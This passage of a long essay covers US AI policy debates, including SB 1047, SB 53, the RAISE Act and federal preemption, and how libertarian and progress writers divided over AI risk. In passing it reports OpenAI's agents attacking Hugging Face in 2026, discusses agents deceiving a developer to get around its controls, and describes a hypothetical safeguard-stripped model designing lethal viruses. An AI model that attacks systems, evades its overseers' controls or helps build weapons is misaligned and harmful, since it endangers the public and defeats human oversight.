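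The signatories of the June letter had noticed the same weakness in the threshold, but they objected because they thought it unfair to the company that trained its model first. If that model costs $150 million to train and the price of computing then halves, a competitor can train an equally capable one for $75 million and escape the rules. The signatories did not ask the state to regulate the competitor too. Newsom's prediction looked reasonable a few months after the veto, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that had taken about a twenty-fifth of the bill's computing threshold to train.

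### The supporters' account

Scott Alexander gave the supporters' side on Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on anonymous supporters. He dismissed Newsom's argument that the bill regulated too few small models, doubting that anyone wanted to reject it for that reason. Opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would leave small developers alone, and supporters had gladly given them. He answered the proposal to regulate uses instead of models by asking whether al-Qaeda would comply with California regulations.

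Alexander thought the bill's supporters had lost to people with better political connections. He named Ron Conway, an investor and one of Newsom's biggest donors, who had apparently lobbied against the bill. He didn't show that Conway or any other donor changed Newsom's mind. He had better evidence about public opinion. After opponents released a poll with loaded wording, people from both sides agreed on a fair question, and Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25%. He was also pleased that Elon Musk supported the bill, because Musk was hard to call an enemy of progress.

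He used the stock market to test whether the bill would have devastated the industry. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI companies' shares by about a third of the damage investors expected from it. The four stocks he checked, including Nvidia and Microsoft, rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the wider market. This makes disaster for the big companies unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss. If investors had expected the bill to cost these companies 2% of their value, the veto would have raised their shares by less than 0.7%, which is easy to miss in a day's trading. Share prices are also a poor measure of the bill's effect on open models that companies give away.

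After the veto, some supporters publicly considered allying with unions and other critics of technology to back a much broader bill. Ball, who had also helped draft a federal bill to block state laws like SB 1047, urged them not to. He called the AI safety movement a "long-term friend" of people who want technology to transform the world for the better, and said it was generally sceptical of massive state intervention. He suggested separate, smaller measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

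Alexander respected the offer but doubted it. He wrote that supporters had already greatly weakened the bill, but the big companies had ignored the concessions and kept predicting disaster. He wanted to see what Ball and the socialists would each offer and take the better deal. Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier AI, and the following year Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill focused on transparency.

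## The split over transparency-only laws

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 is a transparency-only law, which means AI developers must publish safety plans and report incidents but don't need approval before releasing a model. Wiener based much of the bill on a report by Newsom's expert group. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that SB 1047 would destroy open-source AI.

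Most free-market analysts opposed SB 1047. They disagreed about its successor, and those who objected to it had different reasons.

### What California and New York require

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure SB 1047 used. Its full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, puts most of the duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The company decides what to promise in the framework but must then follow it. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

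With each new model, a large developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller developers publish only basic facts, such as the languages a model supports and its intended uses.

The frameworks cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

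Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If an employee who works on these risks warns officials or managers about a serious danger, the developer may not punish them for it. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's fines, which go up to $1 million per violation.

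Wiener had made large concessions to get this far. SB 53 has no duty to take reasonable care, no ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, no shutdown requirement and no audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists further cuts to SB 53 itself, an earlier version of which included audits from 2030, protection for contractors and a maximum fine of $10 million. Fines could have been much higher under SB 1047. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have been fined $100 million for a first violation that caused harm.

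New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, compares the two versions with California's law.

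| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish it, and take reasonable care | Publish it and follow it | Publish and maintain it | Publish it and follow it |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly | No | Yearly | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
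| Special whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on risk | Employees and contractors | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Dean Ball's case for disclosure

Dean Ball, who had made the most careful free-market case against SB 1047, later wanted a federal law that resembled SB 53. In 2024 he and two co-authors had drafted a federal bill to override state laws that they thought effectively banned open research. One of them explained on the blog From the New World that states would keep their powers over fraud, deepfakes and AI in medicine. Courts would presume that users were responsible for misusing a model, and the developer would share responsibility only if the user could show that the model itself had failed.

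Even then, Ball liked one part of SB 1047. Days after the veto, Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, called transparency about safety plans "just a good idea in general" in a podcast discussion with Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*. One of his reasons should appeal to libertarians who prefer liability to regulation. Nobody knows exactly what reasonable care means for a technology that changes so quickly, but if the leading developers publish their plans, a court can compare one company's precautions with those of its peers. Customers and insurers can make the same comparison without waiting for a lawsuit.

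In 2025 Ball spent five months in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan. That autumn he published a draft federal statute and defended it in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He now thought there was enough real-world evidence that frontier models could help people attack computers and engineer dangerous biology. Nobody knew how far those risks would go, but he considered them large enough to justify "modest policy action". He still expected detailed government rules to cause more problems than they solved, so he thought developers should assess and reduce the risks themselves and tell the public how.

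Ball had objected to SB 1047 partly because he wanted policy to respond to known facts. He kept to that principle, but his reading of the facts changed. He had also wanted disclosure before he joined the government, so his position changed less than the 2024 draft alone suggests.

His view of liability changed more. In *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, Ball (2025) tells courts to consider who controlled an AI system and how its developer distributed it, but drops the presumption that the user is to blame. He acknowledged that he had changed his mind about the common law, the rules judges develop case by case. He thought it already held AI companies accountable, though Congress might eventually have to change it.

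Parts of the draft would require more than California does. A developer's safety framework would have to include criteria for stopping training or deployment and name the people responsible. Companies with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States would generally have to publish a document explaining how they want their models to behave, with a section on protecting children. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these requirements. Ball thought the burden was light because most frontier developers already wrote such documents.

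Ball also chose a better threshold than SB 53, whose main duties depend on revenue. The duty to publish a safety framework would apply to any company that had spent $1 billion on AI research and development within three years. Ball mentioned Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release no product until it has built superintelligence. A company like that may earn nothing for years, so SB 53's main duties might not apply until it had already built superintelligence.

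Some AI safety advocates thought disclosure was not enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. That is a fair reading, since the Assembly committee itself described the law as making developers explain "whether and how" they manage such risks. The law also fines a large company for breaking its own promises, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise as little as possible. Ball's reliance on the courts partly answers this objection, because a company that admits in writing to ignoring a known danger will find that document very hard to defend in a negligence case. But this works only for harms small enough that the victims can sue and the company can pay.

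Ball joined OpenAI in 2026 to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He had published his proposal the year before, so the job can't explain it, but it is a reason to read his later statements about AI companies' duties more carefully.

### Costs and compelled speech

Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that SB 53 was less onerous than SB 1047. But in *More on SB 53*, from his newsletter Out of Control, he still concluded that its costs outweighed its benefits for companies of every size. He thought the risks were small and that the law would not reduce them much. This was his main disagreement with Ball, who thought the danger was serious and that information about it was worth the same kind of paperwork.

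Chilson's more specific complaints vary in quality. He worried that a developer might have to publish a new report whenever a stranger modified its model. The law requires a report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, which most naturally means that the developer itself must deploy it. His proposed sentence excluding strangers' changes would have removed the doubt with no downside. Hochul's memo on the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), addressed a related problem by letting developers explain what they didn't know about incidents involving models that others had modified.

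Chilson made a stronger point about the whistleblower rules, which he had heard people call the "Can't Fire AI Doomers Act". If an employee claims retaliation and shows "reasonable cause", a judge can block the dismissal, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. Chilson feared that staff facing layoffs would use this to keep their jobs for months. The law does let a company dismiss someone for unrelated conduct during that time, but this exception may not cover layoffs made to save money, since they aren't a response to anyone's conduct. Only employees who work on critical safety risks have this protection, though, so few people could abuse it.

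The Reason Foundation, which publishes Reason magazine, was more favourable. Its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approved of the law's limited scope but warned that quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments could become "bureaucratic sludge", with companies filing them even when nothing had changed. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, which should reduce unnecessary filings. The usefulness of the summaries depends on whether anybody in the emergency office can understand them.

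Ball's observation that companies already write these documents can support either side. If they do, the law is a small burden, but it also has little effect except on companies that would otherwise have published less or dropped their commitments. The legislature had such companies in mind when it found voluntary reporting too inconsistent to protect the public.

A law that makes companies publish information about their AI systems can also be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, according to the Institute for Law & AI. American courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make a business state plain facts, such as the calories in a meal, but much less tolerant of rules that make it give an opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report how their services might harm children.

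A developer could argue that its chance of causing a catastrophe is that kind of disputed subject. California could reply that SB 53 lets the company state its own view, even that the danger is negligible. The freedom that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised therefore makes the law easier to defend in court. Legislators would strengthen the free-speech objection if they closed the loophole by telling companies what to conclude.

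### Would disclosure lead to licensing?

Some libertarians could tolerate a published safety plan but fear that officials will use it as a basis for stricter regulation. Chilson told small developers to expect their exemption to narrow or disappear. He pointed out that the legislature had more or less announced this in the law's findings, where it wrote that smaller companies' models may one day need "additional legislation".

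He has better evidence in New York. The amended act, printed in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement identifying itself and its main owners and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The text doesn't let officials reject a developer because they dislike its model, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the money owed. This is registration, which is much milder than licensing. But a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, including further reporting requirements, without returning to the legislature, while California officials can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered.

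So far, though, legislators and governors have mostly moved toward weaker rules. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, and Hochul removed the audits and the release ban from New York's law before they took effect. The pressure for stricter rules has come from outside the statutes. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, and a little over a year later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block releases. A critic can call that a slippery slope, but Amodei was reacting to what AI systems had begun to do, and he would probably have reacted the same way if California had passed nothing.

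Other free-market writers would rather not take even the first step. In September 2026 Marc Hyden argued in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* that companies "can and should feel free to self-regulate". The same month the Cato Institute's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* quoted Rikki Schlott as saying that, as a libertarian, she grew suspicious when everybody suddenly became passionate about an issue. Her suspicion is a sensible response to that autumn's alarm, but it applies poorly to SB 53, which came after Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill and waited a year for expert advice.

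Hyden's position is closer to SB 53 than it sounds. Under that law, companies still write their own rules, and the state intervenes mainly when they hide or break them. A libertarian who wants people to honour their contracts may find that easier to accept than standards set by a regulator. The comparison is imperfect because California requires companies to publish a framework, while signing a contract is voluntary.

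### SB 53 since January 2026

There is little evidence on how the law has worked. California's first reports on incidents and whistleblowers, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals, and the incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders therefore can't yet count the filings or judge whether they were useful. Without figures on compliance costs, Chilson's prediction also remains untested.

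The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, which did little damage, reveals a gap in SB 53. Under the law, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore had to report the attack to California only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

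Wiener had narrowed some of the incident categories to cases of actual harm to satisfy opponents. That was a mistake even if one believes disclosure should replace heavier regulation. Pilots report near misses so that investigators can learn from them before anyone dies, and the same information would help courts and insurers judge an AI developer. Reporting serious near misses would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

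From 2027, companies will have 72 hours to report incidents in New York, while the same companies have 15 days to report the same kinds of incident in California. If officials in both states end up with much the same information, New York's shorter deadline will look like needless trouble. But New York's definition of an incident copies California's, so its officials won't necessarily hear about near misses either.

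### Fifty states or one

Many people in the industry could accept SB 53's contents but thought California was the wrong government to write them. Vanessa Day of the American Innovators Network, an industry campaign group, conceded that the law created some transparency. In *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* (Day, 2025), she objected to regulating models state by state and asked for a federal framework. Even Anthropic, when it endorsed the bill, said it would have preferred a federal law.

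Congress could impose a single framework through preemption, passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Libertarians are divided over this because it forces them to choose between federalism and a single national market, both of which they value.

The federalist argument is that a bad state law does limited damage because companies and residents can leave, and other states can see what went wrong. A bad federal law applies nationwide, and lobbyists have only one regulator to capture. Libertarians who oppose world government because nobody could move away from it have a similar but weaker reason to distrust national rules.

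The single-market argument is that people can't escape a state's AI rules by moving away. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, and training a separate one for California would be impractical. If California forbids something, people in Ohio lose it too, although they can't vote in California. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states partly to stop states from obstructing that trade. California's legislators evidently wanted uniform rules within their own state, because SB 53 overrides any city or county law on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025.

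The single-market argument is strong against a law like SB 1047, which could have kept a model from everyone in the country, but weak against a duty to publish, because a company can post one framework on its website for every state. Cooley concluded that companies could run one compliance programme for California and New York if they allowed for the differences. Both states also let officials accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. The argument would be stronger if other states demanded different documents, but the bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share the same core, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

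In 2025 Republicans made the first big attempt at preemption by putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their budget bill, with no federal rule to replace the state laws. Adam Thierer of R Street had been calling since 2024 for such a "learning period", in which states would hold back while courts applied existing law. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. *AI backlash scares hell out of me*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, expressed amazement that progressives and the MAGA right had voted together, leaving Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only vote to keep it. The vote is weak evidence of senators' views on transparency laws, because no state had yet enacted one for frontier AI and several senators were more concerned about state laws that protected children or musicians.

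Ball's draft that autumn was an attempt at a better bargain. It would have barred states for three years from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. General laws on fraud or civil rights would still have applied, and states could have kept regulating the people who use AI. After three years the states would have regained those powers, while the federal transparency rules would have stayed.

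In his article, Ball described this as a bar on enacting state laws, but the draft also bars states from enforcing them, so it might have suspended SB 53's publication duties. He admitted that preemption works best when people agree on the right rules, and that nobody did. He was worried about the number of state bills, which he attributed in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What's up with the states* mostly to legislators' urge to "do something about AI". States are sovereign, he wrote, so the bills would keep coming until Congress stopped them.

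In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act shortly afterwards. A libertarian who wants one national market could still dislike the order, because it used presidential power to press states to drop laws that Congress had declined to override.

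Wiener told The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that preemption was like "Night of the Living Dead" because it kept coming back, but he was open to a national rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he said SB 53 would make a good federal standard. That position put him nearer to Ball than to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wanted a federal law to require reasonable safeguards and let agencies set standards.

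The White House urged Congress again in March 2026 to override state AI laws. By early December Congress had passed neither preemption nor a federal transparency law, although federal officials had begun to control some model releases by other means. The proposals had moved further apart. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, while Bernie Sanders was sponsoring a bill that would ban superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Amodei's five principles fall between those positions but go well beyond disclosure. Ball's compromise might have attracted more support in 2025, when the leading companies were still asking for little more than transparency.

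## Progress and abundance writers divided

Some of the people now worried about AI have spent years asking for more technology and faster growth. Many of them belong to progress studies, a movement of writers and researchers who study what causes technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison named the movement in *The Atlantic* in 2019. Others belong to abundance, a political current that wants government to remove barriers to building housing, energy and infrastructure. Its best-known text is *Abundance*, a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson.

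Nearly all these writers want cities to allow more homes, officials to approve power lines faster and scientists to spend less time on grant applications. If fear of AI came from a dislike of progress, none of them should be afraid of it, but some are. Effective altruists also have much in common with them. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford discuss this overlap, including the two movements' shared roots among California techies and policy-minded economists. The subheading expresses the hope that Marc Andreessen won't read the piece "and polarize everyone again".

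### Cowen from 2024 to 2026

In his March 2023 essay, Cowen was agnostic about where AI would lead. He sounded much surer in a May 2024 Bloomberg column, which The Irish Times ran as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He wrote that "the AI safety movement died" that month and that the real work of making AI safe began.

Cowen pointed out that a Senate working group had just published a plan that favoured research funding and a lead over China. Stock markets were at record highs, which he would not expect if the end were near. No top scientist had published a model in Science or Nature in which AI ended the world. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, had published a model in which AI added only modestly to world output. Bostrom had written a more optimistic book, and his institute at Oxford had closed.

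He argued for going ahead by pointing to history. The people who built the first printing presses and computers solved few safety problems beforehand, and could not have solved many more. Later generations dealt with the problems one at a time, with mixed success, and the printing press was still a boon. He concluded that the way to get safe AI is to build it, let people use it and keep improving it.

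Cowen's obituary for the AI safety movement was premature. That same week, Science published a warning from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty colleagues that people could irreversibly lose control of AI. It was a policy article, not a model, so Cowen's sentence about the journals was literally true. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which California later made compulsory for large developers. Cowen also wrongly said that a California bill, presumably SB 1047, would require approval in advance.

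He has kept making his argument from markets, and by September 2026 he was challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions investors could use. Matthew Yglesias, a columnist who has long campaigned for more housing, answered that the ones he knew made bullish predictions, and that some recommended betting on a rapid rise in share prices. Yglesias explained that safety advocates expect AI to become immensely powerful and think this might kill everyone. For an investor, the power matters more than the danger, so the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. But he found it "a little embarrassing" that their view was so hard to tell apart from optimism.

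Six days later, in *Wednesday assorted links*, Cowen (2026) shared a reply to Yglesias arguing that bond interest rates "would go to the moon" if the only possible futures were ruin and riches. On this argument, nobody would lend at 5% if they would either never be repaid or miss out on an enormous boom.

How much this proves depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a lender wants extra interest to offset the chance that everyone dies before the loan is due. If she thinks the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 5%, she needs about half a percentage point more a year, which is easy to miss among the bond market's ordinary movements. If she thinks it is 85%, she needs more than 20 points. Calm bond markets therefore suggest that few investors expect near-certain extinction within a decade, but they are compatible with the risks that many safety advocates describe. They also count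 against the optimists, because people who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, which would also raise interest rates.

Cowen is calm about AI even though he expects a lot from it, as the statement he signed about its coming power shows. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on Robert Wright’s The God Test* (2026) reproduces a post from May in which he admitted to a worry, though not about extinction. He expected AI to change what people feel awe for, and he was "somewhat worried that it will not go well", because he thought Christianity and the Enlightenment would be hard to match.

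### Crawford, Nielsen and the Institute for Progress

Jason Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a non-profit that promotes a culture of progress. He treats safety as one of the goals of progress. He discussed this view and whether to slow down particular technologies in *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI*, a July 2023 conversation with the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter.

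Crawford's 2021 essay on factories shows how he thinks safety comes about. In 1900, an American who lost a hand in a machine usually had to prove in court that his employer had been negligent, and often failed. From about 1910, the states began making employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. This gave employers and their insurers good reason to put guards on the machines. Legislators had shifted the cost of accidents to the people best able to prevent them, and left engineers to invent the safeguards.

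Libertarians who prefer liability to permits can find much to like in this history, although insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center put Crawford on a panel with a safety lobbyist and a critic of the AI industry to discuss the differences between "accelerationists, safetyists, and skeptics". He presumably represented the accelerationists, a crude label for someone with his views on safety.

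Michael Nielsen, a physicist who had written with Collison about the slowing of science, worked largely on AI from 2011 to 2015 and then went through a personal crisis over whether he should have. He considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book on neural networks offline. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asked whether anyone will ever discover "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions that an ordinary person could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks somebody probably will find one under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make that happen sooner.

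Nielsen doesn't think keeping AI obedient would be enough. In the 1980s and 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have helped it greatly. But whether a recipe leads to ruin also depends on what people have already built. A deadly germ, for example, does little harm to a population that is already immune. Nielsen therefore cares about the order in which inventions arrive, although he fears that some recipes may have no defence, and that the only protection against those is to leave a branch of science alone.

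Nielsen also suspects that many economists dismiss extinction risk because, unlike physicists and chemists, they have little feeling for what may remain undiscovered in the physical world. This theory fits Cowen. It also fits Noah Smith, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Noahpinion. Smith studied physics before he became an economist, and he is now very frightened of engineered viruses. The theory doesn't fit Robin Hanson, who has a master's degree in physics and was still a sceptic in 2023. Nielsen admits that people are right to ask for arguments instead of intuitions, but a responsible person would hesitate to publish a detailed route to extinction.

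The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank founded in 2022, bases policy proposals on a similar concern with the order of inventions. It wants faster permits for power plants and data centres, and would make some of that help conditional on better protection against the theft of AI models. In 2025 it published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals that included using AI to repair insecure software and researching hidden misbehaviour in models. It has also opposed selling advanced chips to China, so it accepts forceful state controls on trade while opposing delays at home. This position is close to the "selective support" that Yudkowsky favoured in 2001. However, the protective projects have to be finished first, and building data centres faster also speeds up the AI development that those projects are meant to protect against.

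### Whether AI resembles earlier technologies

Cowen's comparison of AI with the printing press assumes that the two are the same kind of technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies even though both transformed the world, and they object to treating AI as a separate species. Factory owners needed decades to get much out of electric motors because they had to rebuild their factories around them. If AI spreads in the same way, people will have time to notice problems and fix them.

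In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his defense of the record of human progress, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that engineers develop AI gradually and test it as they go, as they do any other technology. In October 2026, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. On 23 November, Pinker (2026) distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Someone who accepts that distinction can want engineers to be careful and still think that extinction is a fantasy.

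Unlike the printing press, AI already helps to build its successors, and this difference matters a great deal. Suppose a model twice as good makes research go twice as fast, and the last doubling took a year. If each doubling is twice as hard as the one before, the next also takes a year, and progress stays steady. If each is three times as hard, the next takes eighteen months, and progress slows. If each is only one and a half times as hard, the next takes nine months, the one after that takes less than seven, and in theory an endless series of doublings would be over within three years. In practice something would run out first, but a great deal could happen before it did.

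In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) set out the evidence on both sides. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain would need far more money and computing. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. On the other side, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR had access to company data that outsiders can't check. None of this yet shows which of the three cases is real, so it is too early to confidently compare AI with printing or forecast an intelligence explosion.

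### Nuclear power as a warning to both sides

Progress writers mostly agree that the world should have built more nuclear power, and they can draw opposite lessons about AI from its failure.

Crawford described the overregulation of nuclear power in a 2021 review of a book by the engineer Jack Devanney. American rules require nuclear plants to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", even below levels shown to be harmful, and what is reasonable depends partly on what the industry can afford. If coal and nuclear power both cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour and an engineer cuts the cost of nuclear to 4, the regulator can then call another 2 cents' worth of shielding and paperwork reasonable, which cancels the saving. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, but no reactor went from application to commercial operation under it until 2023, when one started up in Georgia.

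The opposite lesson is that accidents can turn the public against a technology. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. Japan switched off all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the shutdown killed more people than the accident did, because electricity prices rose and people heated their homes less in very cold weather. Another Japanese plant, Onagawa, was closer to the earthquake but on higher ground, and it shut down safely but stayed closed for thirteen years. Its owner had been careful but lost the public's trust because of another company's carelessness.

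In the United States, the dates support Crawford's version. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. Regulation was one reason, but demand for electricity was also growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. In Japan and Germany, the Fukushima accident did more damage to the industry than ordinary regulation had done.

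Both lessons apply to AI. Amodei's plan to limit models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities could turn into the nuclear rule, with companies always required to be a little safer than they are, unless legislators specify which test ends the limit. But the industry also has an Onagawa problem. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Like Three Mile Island, the attack did little measurable harm to the public, yet it helped to change the politics of the whole industry. *Roundup #88* (Smith, 2026) reported September polls in which majorities across both parties feared existential risk from AI and thought it was moving too fast. *Roundup #89* (Smith, 2026) reported that Americans had mainly worried about their jobs earlier in the year, but now worried more that AI was becoming too powerful to control. Other events in those weeks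 also frightened people, so the attack doesn't fully explain these fears.

Drug approval has a similarly mixed record. Around 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide, which caused terrible birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Her decision spared many American families the same harm. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and far fewer new drugs reached the market afterward. Most progress writers think the agency has caused decades of needless delay.

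People draw different conclusions about AI from such a record depending on what they think government is for. In *Abundance*, Klein and Thompson don't argue for a weaker state; they complain that governments have piled up so many procedures that they can't deliver what voters elected them to deliver. Somebody who wants a state that can build a railway may also want one that can inspect a data centre. In a March 2023 column, Klein wrote that people must either adapt to AI much faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow it down, and in October 2025 he interviewed Yudkowsky at length on his podcast. Cowen also sees a role for the state. In 2020 he proposed a "state capacity libertarianism" and listed nuclear power among the things it should favour, noting that it needs government support. He has doubts about steering AI in particular.

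### The slowdown calls of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became national news, and within days Amodei called for slower frontier AI development. The abundance writers responded quickly. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) asked why people would build something they believed could destroy the world. He found the conduct of OpenAI's agents troubling but left open whether the insiders' fears were justified or rested on misconceptions about AI and China.

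In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) had changed his mind about the public but not about the danger, having hosted a podcast on AI safety in March 2021. At first he thought little of Coxon's resignation, because he had known for years that many people at AI companies feared their own work. Then he realised that most people assume nobody would build something they truly thought might kill everyone. Coxon acted as they expected a frightened person to act, so they believed him. Yglesias also answered the complaint that safety advocates are strange. He wrote that anyone who devoted a career to superintelligence ten years ago was bound to be eccentric, and that the founders of many successful companies are eccentric too. He asked sceptics to argue about the risk instead.

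Cowen's blog carried one of the most dramatic reversals, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. On 19 September, Cowen's co-author Alex Tabarrok (2026) quoted him at length in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. His reason was that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, and dozens of other open problems in mathematics. He thought that believing in the danger no longer required faith in arguments and extrapolations, only a look at the front page. Tabarrok, a long-standing critic of the FDA, added no comment. Mathematical ability is strong evidence that AI will be powerful, but weaker evidence about whether people can control it.

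Three days later the essayist Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supported a slowdown because he thought it would make AI progress faster in the long run. He adapted a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". People who blame accidents for nuclear power's decline have a reason to agree, since accidents could set AI back in the same way.

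Smith has moved furthest. In March 2023 he published a post titled "LLMs are not going to destroy the human race". On 28 August 2026, before Coxon resigned, he published *Here's how we're all going to die* (Smith, 2026). In it, an angry teenager in 2029 asks a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards for a virus that would end humanity. The model designs a hundred and looks for a laboratory to make them and mail them to him. The danger, as Nielsen had described, comes from a model that obeys its user rather than one that rebels.

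In September Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, wrote that somebody had to make both the sceptics and China "properly scared". He cited the 2024 survey of AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of doom was 5–10%, while a minority's very high figures raised the average to 15–20%. By November, however, he doubted that the debate should be about an intelligence explosion and whether to slow frontier AI development to prevent one. On 4 December, in *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), he called protection against AI-designed diseases the most pressing issue facing humanity. He argued that natural germs kill by accident but people could now design them to kill on purpose, and that the year's cyberattacks had shown that plenty of people would be willing to try.

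Slowing frontier AI development would offer only limited protection against that teenager, whose model is already well behind the best. It would delay the day when trailing models become good enough, but it wouldn't stop a laboratory from filling his order. Requiring laboratories to check what they are making, and for whom, would address the danger more directly. That rule would restrict biology firms but leave AI companies free to develop their models as fast as they liked.

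## How safety advocates answered the charge of betrayal

Yglesias and Smith could worry about AI without anyone calling them traitors to libertarianism, because neither was a libertarian. Yudkowsky had been one, and Thiel had helped fund his work. Yudkowsky and others who share his fears have answered the charge of betrayal in several ways, not all of them consistent with one another.

### One exception to a general rule

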